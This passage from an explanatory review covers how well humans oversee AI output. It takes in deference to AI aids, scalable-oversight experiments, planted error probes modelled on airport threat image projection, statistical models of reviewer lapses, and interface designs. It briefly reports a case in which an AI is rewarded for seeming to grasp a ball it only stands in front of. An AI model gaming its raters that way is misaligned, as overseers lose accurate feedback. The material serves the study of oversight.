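| Coin flip | Tosses a coin in every disagreement | 2.42 | 0.27 too low |

Under optimal weighting, the combined d′ is the square root of 2² + 3², which corresponds to about 96% accuracy. People's performance was closest to the probability matching model, the second least efficient. The model is named after a habit seen in gambling experiments, where people who know that one option wins 70% of the time choose it about 70% of the time, although they would win more by choosing it every time.

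Participants probably weren't matching probabilities, because that model predicts a much stronger pull towards the aid's verdict than they showed. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. People might defer in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are. Or they might adjust their criterion in the right direction after hearing the verdict, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the second explanation, because the first fits only if people's rates of deferring are spread evenly from never to always, whereas nearly everyone under-adjusted. Researchers could test the two by varying how clear the pictures are, because only the second predicts that people will override the aid more often when their own evidence is strong.

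People also failed to use information the aid gave them. In two of the experiments, each verdict came with a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was, but participants gained no more from those verdicts than from plain ones. Weighting their own judgment and the aid's equally would have worked nearly as well as ideal weighting, so the difficulty of knowing how accurate each was can't be the whole explanation. Even a crude rule, such as deferring only when the number is high, should have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people were saving themselves effort. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference.

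Some of Bartlett and McCarley's participants may not have realised that the aid was better than they were, although they had most of what they needed to make the comparison. They knew the aid's accuracy and learned after every picture whether they had been right. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told people an algorithm's accuracy and gave them feedback on their own, and found that the comparison encouraged them to rely on the algorithm selectively.

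"Inefficient" doesn't mean careless in these experiments. Participants moved their criterion by about 0.6, half as far as would have been best for overall accuracy. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 67 of them wrong, a person with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0.6 for rejecting the aid would accept 23 wrong verdicts and reject 51 right ones. With the best criterion, about 1.3, they would accept 41 wrong verdicts and reject 10 right ones. Their total mistakes would fall from 74 to 51, but their misses would nearly double. An employer who worries mainly about missed errors might prefer the inefficient reviewer. (*Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 paper, likewise separates taking too little advice from being unable to tell right advice from wrong.)

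The simulated aid's mistakes were also unrelated to how hard each picture was for people. A language model may well make mistakes on the same questions that people find hard, in which case the reviewer's second opinion adds less than it does in these cognitive models.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Scalable oversight means methods for helping people judge AI systems more capable than themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested a simple form of it on 106 UK freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Most knew little about these subjects, and their first answers were close to guesses.

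For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without help from AI, they gave their final estimates. Half the participants also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

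| | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Participants with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research suggestions | 73% |

Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The group with suggestions did slightly worse in the first of two waves of participants, but not in the second. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

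When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer made participants more confident in the wrong choice, and their own research then made them even more confident. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding nothing against an answer can be a good reason to believe it. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong, and research exposes 10 of those errors without casting doubt on any right answer. A sensible person should then raise their confidence in the other 90 answers from 75% to 83%, even though 15 of them are wrong. But their confidence in the 10 exposed errors should fall to zero, so their average confidence in all 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute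 this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

The bias is a plausible explanation, but people who can't understand a legal source may also misjudge it without favouring either side. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so misleading online material about a few of them could have affected the average. Participants also showed some discernment, since they moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong.

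The researchers had earlier asked 192 people to answer four such questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. The AI alone got 75% right and people who used it got 69%. Another group also saw the AI's arguments for both possible answers and got 73%, which was not clearly different from the AI alone.

These results seem to conflict with an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam-style factual questions, people did best when they asked the model nothing. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. This is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

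A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answer on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without catching any AI errors on the questions they don't know. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions, and the AI gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person guesses the rest and scores 55% (40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%). Together they score 82% (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%). If the questions become so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores 70%, the same as the AI alone.

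Longer conversations might reflect harder questions, so the message counts don't prove that people used this strategy. But the pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people had no time to read the full text and would rarely have known the answer beforehand. The same explanation therefore doesn't carry over to the earlier gain on those questions.

The choice of comparison also affects whether an oversight method looks successful. In some earlier experiments, researchers made the AI argue for a wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who accepted every answer would score only 50%. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing methods with the accuracy of an AI that gives the answer it considers best. They know of no published test in which human judges, helped by any such method, beat that standard with a leading model. They tested only simple methods, not full debates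 between AI systems, and they warn that expert judges might do better. People in their study always saw the AI's answer before doing their research, so the results can't show how much they would have gained by reaching their own verdict first.

### Caution towards algorithms

People sometimes avoid algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than a person's, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked people to look for fractures in X-rays that came with advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human.

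People took longer to decide when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a human. In the accumulation model, the delay came from higher thresholds, meaning that people needed more evidence before deciding. The rates of accumulation and people's prior preferences didn't differ, so the researchers concluded that participants were more cautious but didn't see the algorithm as less reliable. The delay remained when the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists instead of laypeople.

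This extra caution could help a reviewer, as in the last row of the table of accept and reject times. But if both thresholds rise and the evidence is misleading, the caution might only slow the reviewer down, because more of the same evidence won't help. Strickland and colleagues found almost no change in thresholds, but they compared having an aid with having none, whereas van Maanen and colleagues compared two labels for the source of the advice. A label may also lose its effect once someone has seen the AI give a long run of right answers.

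The topic of the question also matters. *A race to belief* (2025) studied whether people would rather consult an AI or a human, using a related model in which a single balance of evidence drifts towards one of two boundaries. The balance drifted towards the AI for knowledge questions and towards the human for social ones. Choosing whom to ask differs from judging an answer, but the result suggests that people who are wary of a chatbot's advice about a friend may still trust the dates and dosages it gives.

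### From seconds to minutes

Psychologists developed accumulation models for simple choices that people usually make in less than about 1.5 seconds. The air-traffic decisions took about two seconds. Kaufman and Murali's programmers took around 100 seconds to judge an assertion, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent several minutes on each coding task.

Most of these models assume that a decision comes from one continuous build-up of evidence. Boag and colleagues accept that this becomes less plausible as decisions get longer, because the person may go through several stages. In defence of the models, they report close fits and sensible results for tasks with average response times of 2 to 10 seconds. They also cite simulations in which researchers deliberately broke the assumption, with average response times of up to 7.4 seconds. The standard models still fitted well and gave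 reasonable estimates.

The simulations are reassuring about the estimates, but they also mean that a close fit is weak evidence that a person made the decision in one continuous process. A poor fit can sometimes reveal a wrong assumption. In one study that Boag and colleagues describe, participants handled several overlapping items, and the model fitted badly when the researchers made the wrong assumption about whether people processed them together or one after another. Boag and colleagues advise looking for other evidence of a single process, especially when responses are slow. Models with several stages exist, but some take a lot of computing to fit, and data from less controlled settings may not be enough to determine what happens at each stage.

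The assumption that evidence builds up at a steady rate does not hold for a reviewer reading a report. They may read for a minute without learning anything that bears on the error, then open a source and find one figure that settles whether the report is wrong. If they never open the source, the evidence for "reject" may not build up at all, and lowering the threshold would not help them catch the error. It is also hard to collect enough data, since 2,400 judgements at two minutes each would take 80 hours per person.

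The models should work best where review resembles the laboratory task, such as approving an agent's commands every few seconds. For longer reviews, researchers might be able to model the small decisions, such as whether a figure in a summary matches the one in an open spreadsheet. They would still need a separate explanation of how the reviewer decides what to look at next.

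## Fitting the models to probe data

The models of memory, attention and judgement contain numbers that nobody can observe directly, such as how fast a reviewer's memory of the last AI error fades or how often their attention lapses. Researchers can estimate these numbers from the reviewer's decisions, but only if they know which outputs were wrong. They can't get this from an ordinary review log, because a missed error looks the same there as a correct output.

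The usual solution is to insert probes into the reviewer's work. No published study seems to have fitted memory and vigilance terms together to data on human review of AI output. Researchers have fitted them separately, and to other tasks. Gyles and colleagues estimated lapses in people watching a simulated computer network, and Rawshan and colleagues fitted memory models to people predicting an AI's decisions.

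### How many probes are enough

Suppose that reviewers miss about 30% of errors, and that their employer wants to estimate this miss rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of wrong outputs needed is:

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7/0.05² ≈ 323

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the employer would have to verify about 32,000 ordinary outputs to find that many errors. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about three years, and that person would miss errors too.

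Detecting a change in the miss rate takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 30% to 35% between the first and last hour of a session, researchers would need almost 1,400 wrong probes in each of those hours, spread over many reviewers.

These figures assume that responses are independent, which they aren't if many reviewers see the same few errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent experiment, catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across six silent defects, and differences between the defects accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in whether a participant caught one. With that much variation, 323 responses to 20 different errors would give only as much precision as about 100 independent responses, and the margin of error would widen from 5 points to about 9. Showing the same 20 errors to thousands more people couldn't reduce the margin below about 8 points.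 An employer who wants to know how often reviewers miss errors in general therefore needs many different errors as well as many responses.

### Threat image projection

Airports have long measured their baggage screeners with planted threats. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales say the principle is older than airport screening and quote a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about radar operators and industrial inspection.

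In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener looks at the bag again without the fake threat, because the bag could still contain a real one. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

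Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats. They wanted to know how many threats a screener must see before the hit rate says something about that person. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have a reliability of:

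kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The airport's data fitted this formula, and a screener needed about 100 projected threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who receives two wrong probes per working day.

| Wrong probes | Reliability | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.37 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 200 |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, such as dividing people into two rough groups. For decisions that affect someone's job or training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, so an employer could need most of a year's data to judge a single reviewer fairly. The table applies to AI review only if reviewers differ from one another about as much as screeners do. The figure of 100 also holds only if the probes are hard enough that people catch less than 90% of them on average, because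 when nearly everyone catches nearly all of them, the remaining differences are mostly luck.

Screeners' TIP scores also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. The covert tests make it more credible that screeners who are good at catching planted threats are good at catching threats in general, although the items in these tests were planted too.

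### Planting errors in AI output

In 2024, Rosco Hunter and colleagues proposed "reliance drills", exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors, or "canaries", in agents' output. According to the paper, a missed canary is direct evidence of degraded judgement, and an employer could respond to it with a break, a change of task or retraining.

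A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is exhausted. Suppose an alert reviewer misses 30% of canaries, an exhausted one misses 60%, and reviewers are exhausted 10% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the reviewer is exhausted rises from 10% to only 18%, and after three misses in a row it is still only 47%. An employer who ordered a break after every miss would mostly send alert people to rest. That may be harmless, but ordering retraining after every miss would be expensive and unfair.

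Researchers who don't want to write their own errors can use existing collections. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of questions with long solutions, some correct and some flawed, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. The flaws came from several sources. In some sets, a language model introduced them and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote them.

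The paper also describes two older collections. PRM800K has 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. FELM covers several fields and includes an explanation of each error, but two thirds of its questions are fairly easy or general, such as school mathematics and requests for recommendations.

These collections suit laboratory experiments better than workplaces, because a Lojban exercise would stand out among insurance letters. The flaws in *FindTheFlaws* are also serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so researchers can't use them to measure how often people miss a small error in an otherwise sound report.

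A workplace probe needs an extra safeguard because a reviewer may approve it. The review software has to intercept a planted command before an agent runs it, and remove a planted mistake from a report before a customer reads it.

### Correct probes and what to record

Some probes have to be correct outputs, because researchers can't separate d′ from c without a false-alarm rate. Standard TIP records only hits and misses, so it can't provide one. Some airports instead use complete prerecorded bags, including harmless ones, so they can also measure false alarms.

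Correct probes should go through the same editing as wrong ones. Otherwise reviewers could learn to spot the editing and ignore the errors. One way to edit a correct probe is to replace a sentence with an equally accurate one wherever a wrong probe would have a false one.

For each probe, researchers would need a record of the following.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Whether the output is correct, and the type of error | Catch rates differ greatly between errors |
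| Time and number of outputs since the reviewer last noticed an error | Estimating how fast the memory of an error fades |
| Position in the session, and time since the last break | Estimating the vigilance decrement |
| Evidence opened | Separating skipped checks from failed recognition |
| Response, and the error the reviewer named | Excluding rejections for the wrong reason |
| Time taken | Fitting evidence accumulation models |
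| Confidence | Showing how hits and false alarms change together as the reviewer requires more evidence |

Recording which error a reviewer names matters because reviewers can reject a flawed output for the wrong reason. A reviewer who rejects a report because of its tone, when its total is also wrong, hasn't detected the error in the total. Recchia and colleagues complain that most research on oversight methods checks only whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether those who reject a solution have found its actual flaw.

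Asking reviewers how much they trust an AI can't replace recording what they did. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as an action, separate from the feeling of trust, because people also rely on an AI to save time or effort. They also point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Such outputs make poor probes because researchers can't say whether accepting them was a miss.

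### The probability of one response

With these records, researchers can write down how likely each response is. The simplest version multiplies three terms:

P(reject) = q × (1 − φ) × D

Here q is the probability that the reviewer checks the output, φ is the lapse rate, and D is the probability that an attentive reviewer who has checked the output will reject it. D is Φ(d′/2 − c) for a wrong output and Φ(−d′/2 − c) for a correct one.

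Memory and vigilance enter through q and φ:

log-odds of q = a₀ + a₁ × B

log-odds of φ = b₀ + b₁ × t

B is the activation of the reviewer's memories of past AI errors, and t is the time since their last break. a₁ should be positive if fading memories make people skip checks, and b₁ should be positive if attention fades during a session. Researchers could also let the criterion c vary, for example with the share of errors the reviewer has noticed so far.

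This version assumes that reviewers accept everything they haven't checked. If a reviewer rejected even one unchecked output, the model would give that response a probability of zero, whatever parameter values were chosen. A usable version therefore needs to include a small probability that reviewers reject an output without checking it.

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that a model with those values gives to the responses people made. Stocco and colleagues explain how to calculate it one response at a time for ACT-R models. For a reviewer, the method goes through the log in order, adding a memory trace whenever the reviewer notices an error and using the current activation to calculate the probability of the next response. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood. In practice, researchers add their logarithms instead, because the product of hundreds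 of probabilities is too small for a computer to handle accurately.

### Why the log has to show what reviewers opened

Suppose reviewers see 200 wrong probes, open the relevant evidence for 120 of them and catch 84 of those. If we ignore lapses for now, the best estimate of q is 120/200 = 0.6, because reviewers check 120 of the 200 outputs. The best estimate of D is 84/120 = 0.7, because they catch 84 of the 120 errors they check.

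Without the record of what reviewers opened, researchers know only that the reviewers caught 84 of 200 errors, or 42%. Any values of q and D that multiply to 0.42 then fit equally well.

| Probability of checking (q) | Detection after a check (D) | Log-likelihood without the record | Log-likelihood with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | −136.1 | −207.9 |
| 0.84 | 0.50 | −136.1 | −250.7 |

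The last two columns describe different data, so their numbers can be compared only within a column. With the record, the first pair makes the data about four billion billion times as probable as the second does. Without it, both pairs make the data equally probable, and ten thousand more probes wouldn't change that.

The value of D affects what an employer should do. If D is 0.7, software that makes reviewers open the evidence every time could raise the catch rate from 42% to 70%. If D is 0.5, the same software would raise it only to 50%, and better training might be a better investment.

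When the review software can't log what people open, researchers could have it open the evidence automatically for a random half of the probes. The catch rate on those probes estimates D, and dividing the catch rate on the other probes by D estimates q. This works only if people read evidence opened for them as carefully as evidence they chose to open.

Even a good log has a similar problem. If people mostly check odd-looking outputs, a D of 0.7 may be too high for the errors they leave unchecked. Opening a document also isn't the same as reading it, so the log will show a check even if someone opens the right spreadsheet and overlooks the incorrect cell.

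### Estimating values for each reviewer

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the observed responses most probable. In the example of 200 probes, these values are simple proportions. For a full model, a computer has to search for them, and the search can stop too early. When Stocco and colleagues estimated likelihoods by running an ACT-R model thousands of times, random variation between runs made a standard search method settle on values that were visibly not the best. Starting the search from several places reduces this risk, as does calculating the probabilities directly from formulas where possible.

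The primer also shows why fitting a model to summaries is risky. In one example, people playing a card-guessing game could repeat their last guess or change it. Fitting a memory model to one person's overall rate of repeating guesses gave an estimated memory decay of 0.47, but fitting it to the separate rates after wins and losses gave 0.12. A model fitted only to a reviewer's overall miss rate could be just as misleading about how fast the reviewer forgets.

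Averages over people can also mislead. Stocco and colleagues describe a comparison of three models of how people parse sentences, in which one model best fitted the group's average but another consistently fitted individuals better. Fitting each reviewer separately avoids this problem, but most reviewers will have seen too few probes for a stable estimate.

Hierarchical Bayesian models assume that reviewers differ but come from a common population, so an estimate for one reviewer also draws on data from the others. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of checked errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. A reviewer who has caught 4 out of 10 would get an estimate of about 60%. One who has caught 40 out of 100 would get about 45%, because there is much more evidence that this person is below average.

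### Testing the fit

Before collecting real data, researchers should test whether their fitting method can recover known parameter values. They choose a value for each parameter, simulate reviewers who behave accordingly, fit the model to the simulated responses and compare the estimates with the chosen values.

A simulation of this kind would immediately reveal that the record of opened evidence is missing, and that lapses are hard to separate from failed recognition. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they check, the lapse rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, with a higher D offsetting a higher lapse rate. Adding some blatant errors makes it possible to separate the two, because an attentive reviewer would catch nearly all of them. If reviewers miss 20 of 200 blatant errors after opening the evidence, the lapse rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points.

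Timing creates a problem for any attempt to fit memory and vigilance together. Suppose a reviewer notices an error five minutes into a session and no more after that. From then on, the time since the last error and the time on the task grow together, minute by minute. If the reviewer begins to miss errors, no fit to that session can tell a fading memory from fading attention. Researchers can pull the two apart by placing wrong probes and breaks at random. A break restores attention but does nothing to refresh the memory of the last error, whereas a caught probe refreshes the memory without giving the reviewer any rest. (The probe changes the reviewer's later behaviour, of course, so the model has to include probes among the errors that the reviewer remembers.)

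With real data, researchers need to compare the model with simpler ones, including very crude ones. Stocco and colleagues compare two memory models of one person's 64 guesses in the card game. They use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L for a model with k fitted parameters and likelihood L. A lower score is better.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
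| Memory with one decay rate | 2 | −45.88 | 95.8 |
| Memory with a variable decay rate | 3 | −43.32 | 92.6 |
| Coin flip | 0 | −44.36 | 88.7 |

Stocco and colleagues report that the second memory model beats the first even after the penalty for its extra parameter. But by their formula for random guessing, guessing scores better than either model. For another person in the same data, the simpler memory model did far better than guessing. A researcher who compared only memory models could easily miss that none of them explained a particular reviewer's behavior.

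A logistic regression is the obvious alternative to a memory or attention model of reviewers. It treats the log-odds of a catch as a weighted sum of the recorded factors, such as error type, position in the session and time since the last error, without any theory of how they affect the reviewer. Researchers would fit both models to part of the data, then score each on the remaining probes by the natural log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a reviewer catches a probe, a model that gave the catch an 80% chance scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, and one that gave it 60% scores −0.51. The model with the higher total predicts better.

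Holding back all the probes from some reviewers, or all the probes for some types of error, is a harder and more useful test than holding back probes at random. With random selection, both models are tested on reviewers and errors that were also in the data used to fit them.

The regression may well predict better on sessions like those it was fitted to, since it can follow any steady trend in the data, but the cognitive model should do better when conditions change. For example, researchers could fit both models to sessions with randomly timed breaks, then test them on sessions in which errors suddenly become rarer. If the regression predicts those sessions just as well, there is little practical reason to prefer the more complicated cognitive model.

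### When probes give the wrong answer

Reviewers may recognise probes as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate images from a sample of 600 projected threats. The screeners saw technical flaws in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenes in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse that should have contained it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. Screeners who notice such problems might start to look for signs of a fake and pay less attention to the threats.

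Recognisable probes would make reviewers appear better than they are. If reviewers catch 60% of real errors but recognise a third of the probes as fakes, their measured catch rate will be 73%. A probe made by changing a figure in a text can be recognisable because the new figure contradicts a later sentence where a real error would not, or because it has one decimal place too many.

Real errors from past reviews would look more natural, but most of them are on record because somebody caught them. Probes made from caught errors leave out the errors that are hardest to catch, so the estimated catch rate is again too high. Errors found later, through a customer's complaint or a program failure in use, would make better probes.

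Probes also make errors more common. If 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, adding 20 wrong probes raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 2.9%. People tend to lower their criterion when errors are more common, so reviewers may catch more errors during the measurement than they otherwise would. Researchers could vary the number of probes between reviewers and estimate the catch rate without probes.

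Reviewers can also learn to recognize individual probes. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the two image libraries held about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Screeners saw an average of about 1,650 projected threats each in four years, so they must have seen many of the objects repeatedly. A distinctive mistake in a report is probably easier to remember than an X-ray of a knife, and reviewers can warn one another about it.

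Rewards and penalties give people a reason to share such warnings. Some airports already pay or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to rate their performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer might reject anything that resembles a probe and hurry through the rest.

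Errors that nobody thought to plant are the hardest problem. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors of the planted types but only 10% of other types, which make up a quarter of real errors. Their true catch rate is then 62.5%, but nobody could tell that from the probe data. Experts could check a random sample of accepted outputs for unfamiliar errors, but a small sample would leave much uncertainty. If they checked 300 and found none, such errors could still be present in up to 1% of accepted outputs (at 95% confidence), even if the experts missed nothing. Nobody can make probes for tasks where no expert can establish the right answer.

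### Using a fitted model

A model that predicts misses could help an employer decide which outputs need a second reviewer. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors and the first reviewers miss 6 of them. A second reviewer has time for 200 outputs and catches 70% of the errors in them. If the model picks 200 outputs that contain 4 of the 6 missed errors, the second reviewer will catch about 2.8 of those errors. If the 200 outputs are chosen at random, the second reviewer will catch about 0.8. Both numbers would be lower if the second reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the first reviewers.

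Employers could also use a model to set the length of sessions. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, mentions a study of TIP data in which detection fell after ten minutes, but only when the workload was high. A fitted model could show whether a limit is worthwhile for a particular kind of review. If an attentive reviewer catches 75% of errors, a rise in the lapse rate from 5% to 7%, as in Gyles and colleagues' experiment, lowers the catch rate only from 71% to 70%. A rise to 30% would lower it to 53%, which would make more frequent breaks easy to justify.

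Researchers could fit similar models to the judges in a debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Besides making the final decision, the judge could rate each claim as true or false and give a confidence level. A few debates might then provide enough ratings to estimate the judge's d′ and to show which kinds of misleading claim the judge accepts. But someone would have to establish whether each claim is true, and ratings from the same debate are not independent of each other.

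For developers who train models on human ratings, the most useful application may be to correct the ratings. If a share r of outputs gets rejected, and probes give a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate FA, the true share of wrong outputs is:

p = (r − FA)/(H − FA)

Suppose reviewers reject 4% of outputs, with a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The true error rate is then 5%, and about 3% of the accepted outputs are wrong. This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 3%, the estimated error rate would be only 2.6%, so a developer would need many correct probes before relying on the correction. The formula also doesn't show which of the accepted outputs are wrong.

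In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a more ambitious correction that models what the rater believed the AI had done. They use the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters, watching on video, approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the AI for holding its hand there. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could instead treat their approval as approval of grasping.

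In the mathematical version, the rater's score is a sum over the features they care about, with the value of each feature multiplied by how strongly they believe it to be present:

score = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

Suppose a rater values a correct total at 4 points and clear writing at 1. They give 5 points to a clear report with a wrong total because they haven't noticed the mistake. If the developer knows the rater believed the total was correct, they can treat the score as evidence that the rater values correct totals and clear writing, rather than wrong totals.

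Knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough to work out what they value. If this rater assumes that every clear report has a correct total and every unclear one a wrong total, we can learn from their scores only that the two features are worth 5 points together. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it disappears when the rater's beliefs about different outputs cover enough combinations of features. In the example, it would be enough to show the rater a clear report and point out that its total is wrong. The rater would give it 1 point for clarity, which leaves 4 for the correct total.

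Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. They first assume that developers know exactly what raters believe, then relax this assumption. They show that a broader model of raters' beliefs is sufficient if it can represent everything the true model could, and suggest building it from an existing AI model. A model fitted to probes might supply some of the missing information about raters' beliefs, such as the chance that a rater who never opened the spreadsheet believed the total was correct. Its estimates would be least reliable for types of error that nobody had planted.

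## Interfaces that get reviewers to check

Most review screens let people accept an output without opening anything. Designers can build checking into the task or encourage people to check voluntarily. Either way, checking takes time, and a design that makes people more suspicious may also make them reject more correct outputs. People may also switch off a design that annoys them enough.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

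Medicine and aviation have long used cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, which interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think before going on. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

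In some versions, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, before seeing the suggestion, they had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer, which they could then revise.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
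| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than having to wait.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people with an obstacle also rejected more good suggestions. The table implies that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% when it was behind an obstacle, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the obstacles would add about 10 right answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 48. They would be worthwhile only if accepting an error did more than five times as much harm as rejecting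 a correct answer.

People rated the obstacles as more complex to use. They also did best against wrong advice in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who went by user ratings could easily pick the wrong version. When the AI was wrong, forcing improved people's ability to find the right ingredient by nearly the same amount whether or not they enjoy hard thinking. Those who do improved from 8% to 29%, and the others from 9% to 26%. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, which is how researchers often describe its effect.

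Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), researchers left out part of the AI's explanation so that people would have to work out the rest. They tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but a full explanation worked better still. In tasks like these, a full explanation probably lets people check the suggestion directly, and leaving parts out makes the check harder.

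An interface that makes reviewers disagree with an AI more often does not necessarily help them detect its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an AI presented its advice. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

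### Independent judgements with a tiebreaker

People who answer first may cling to their answer. According to *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. The paper's alternative is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, without ever showing the person the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the advice.

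The researchers simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, deepfakes, news headlines and other subjects. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. But in a live trial, tiebreakers would know that two earlier judgements had conflicted, which might change how they decide.

The procedure's higher overall accuracy came with more missed errors. Compared with showing people the advice, it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so in 1,000 cases the procedure would overturn about 80 fewer correct answers but let through about 27 more wrong ones. Showing people the advice is better if letting an error through is more than about three times as bad as overturning a correct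 answer.

Whether the procedure gives more right answers depends mostly on how good people are at the task. Let h be the chance that a person is right without help, and a the chance that the AI is. Among people who disagree with the AI, let A be the share who adopt its advice when it is right, and B the share who adopt it when it is wrong. The paper's formulas assume that everyone is equally skilled and that people and the AI make their mistakes independently. With a little rearranging, they show that the tiebreaker is more accurate overall if:

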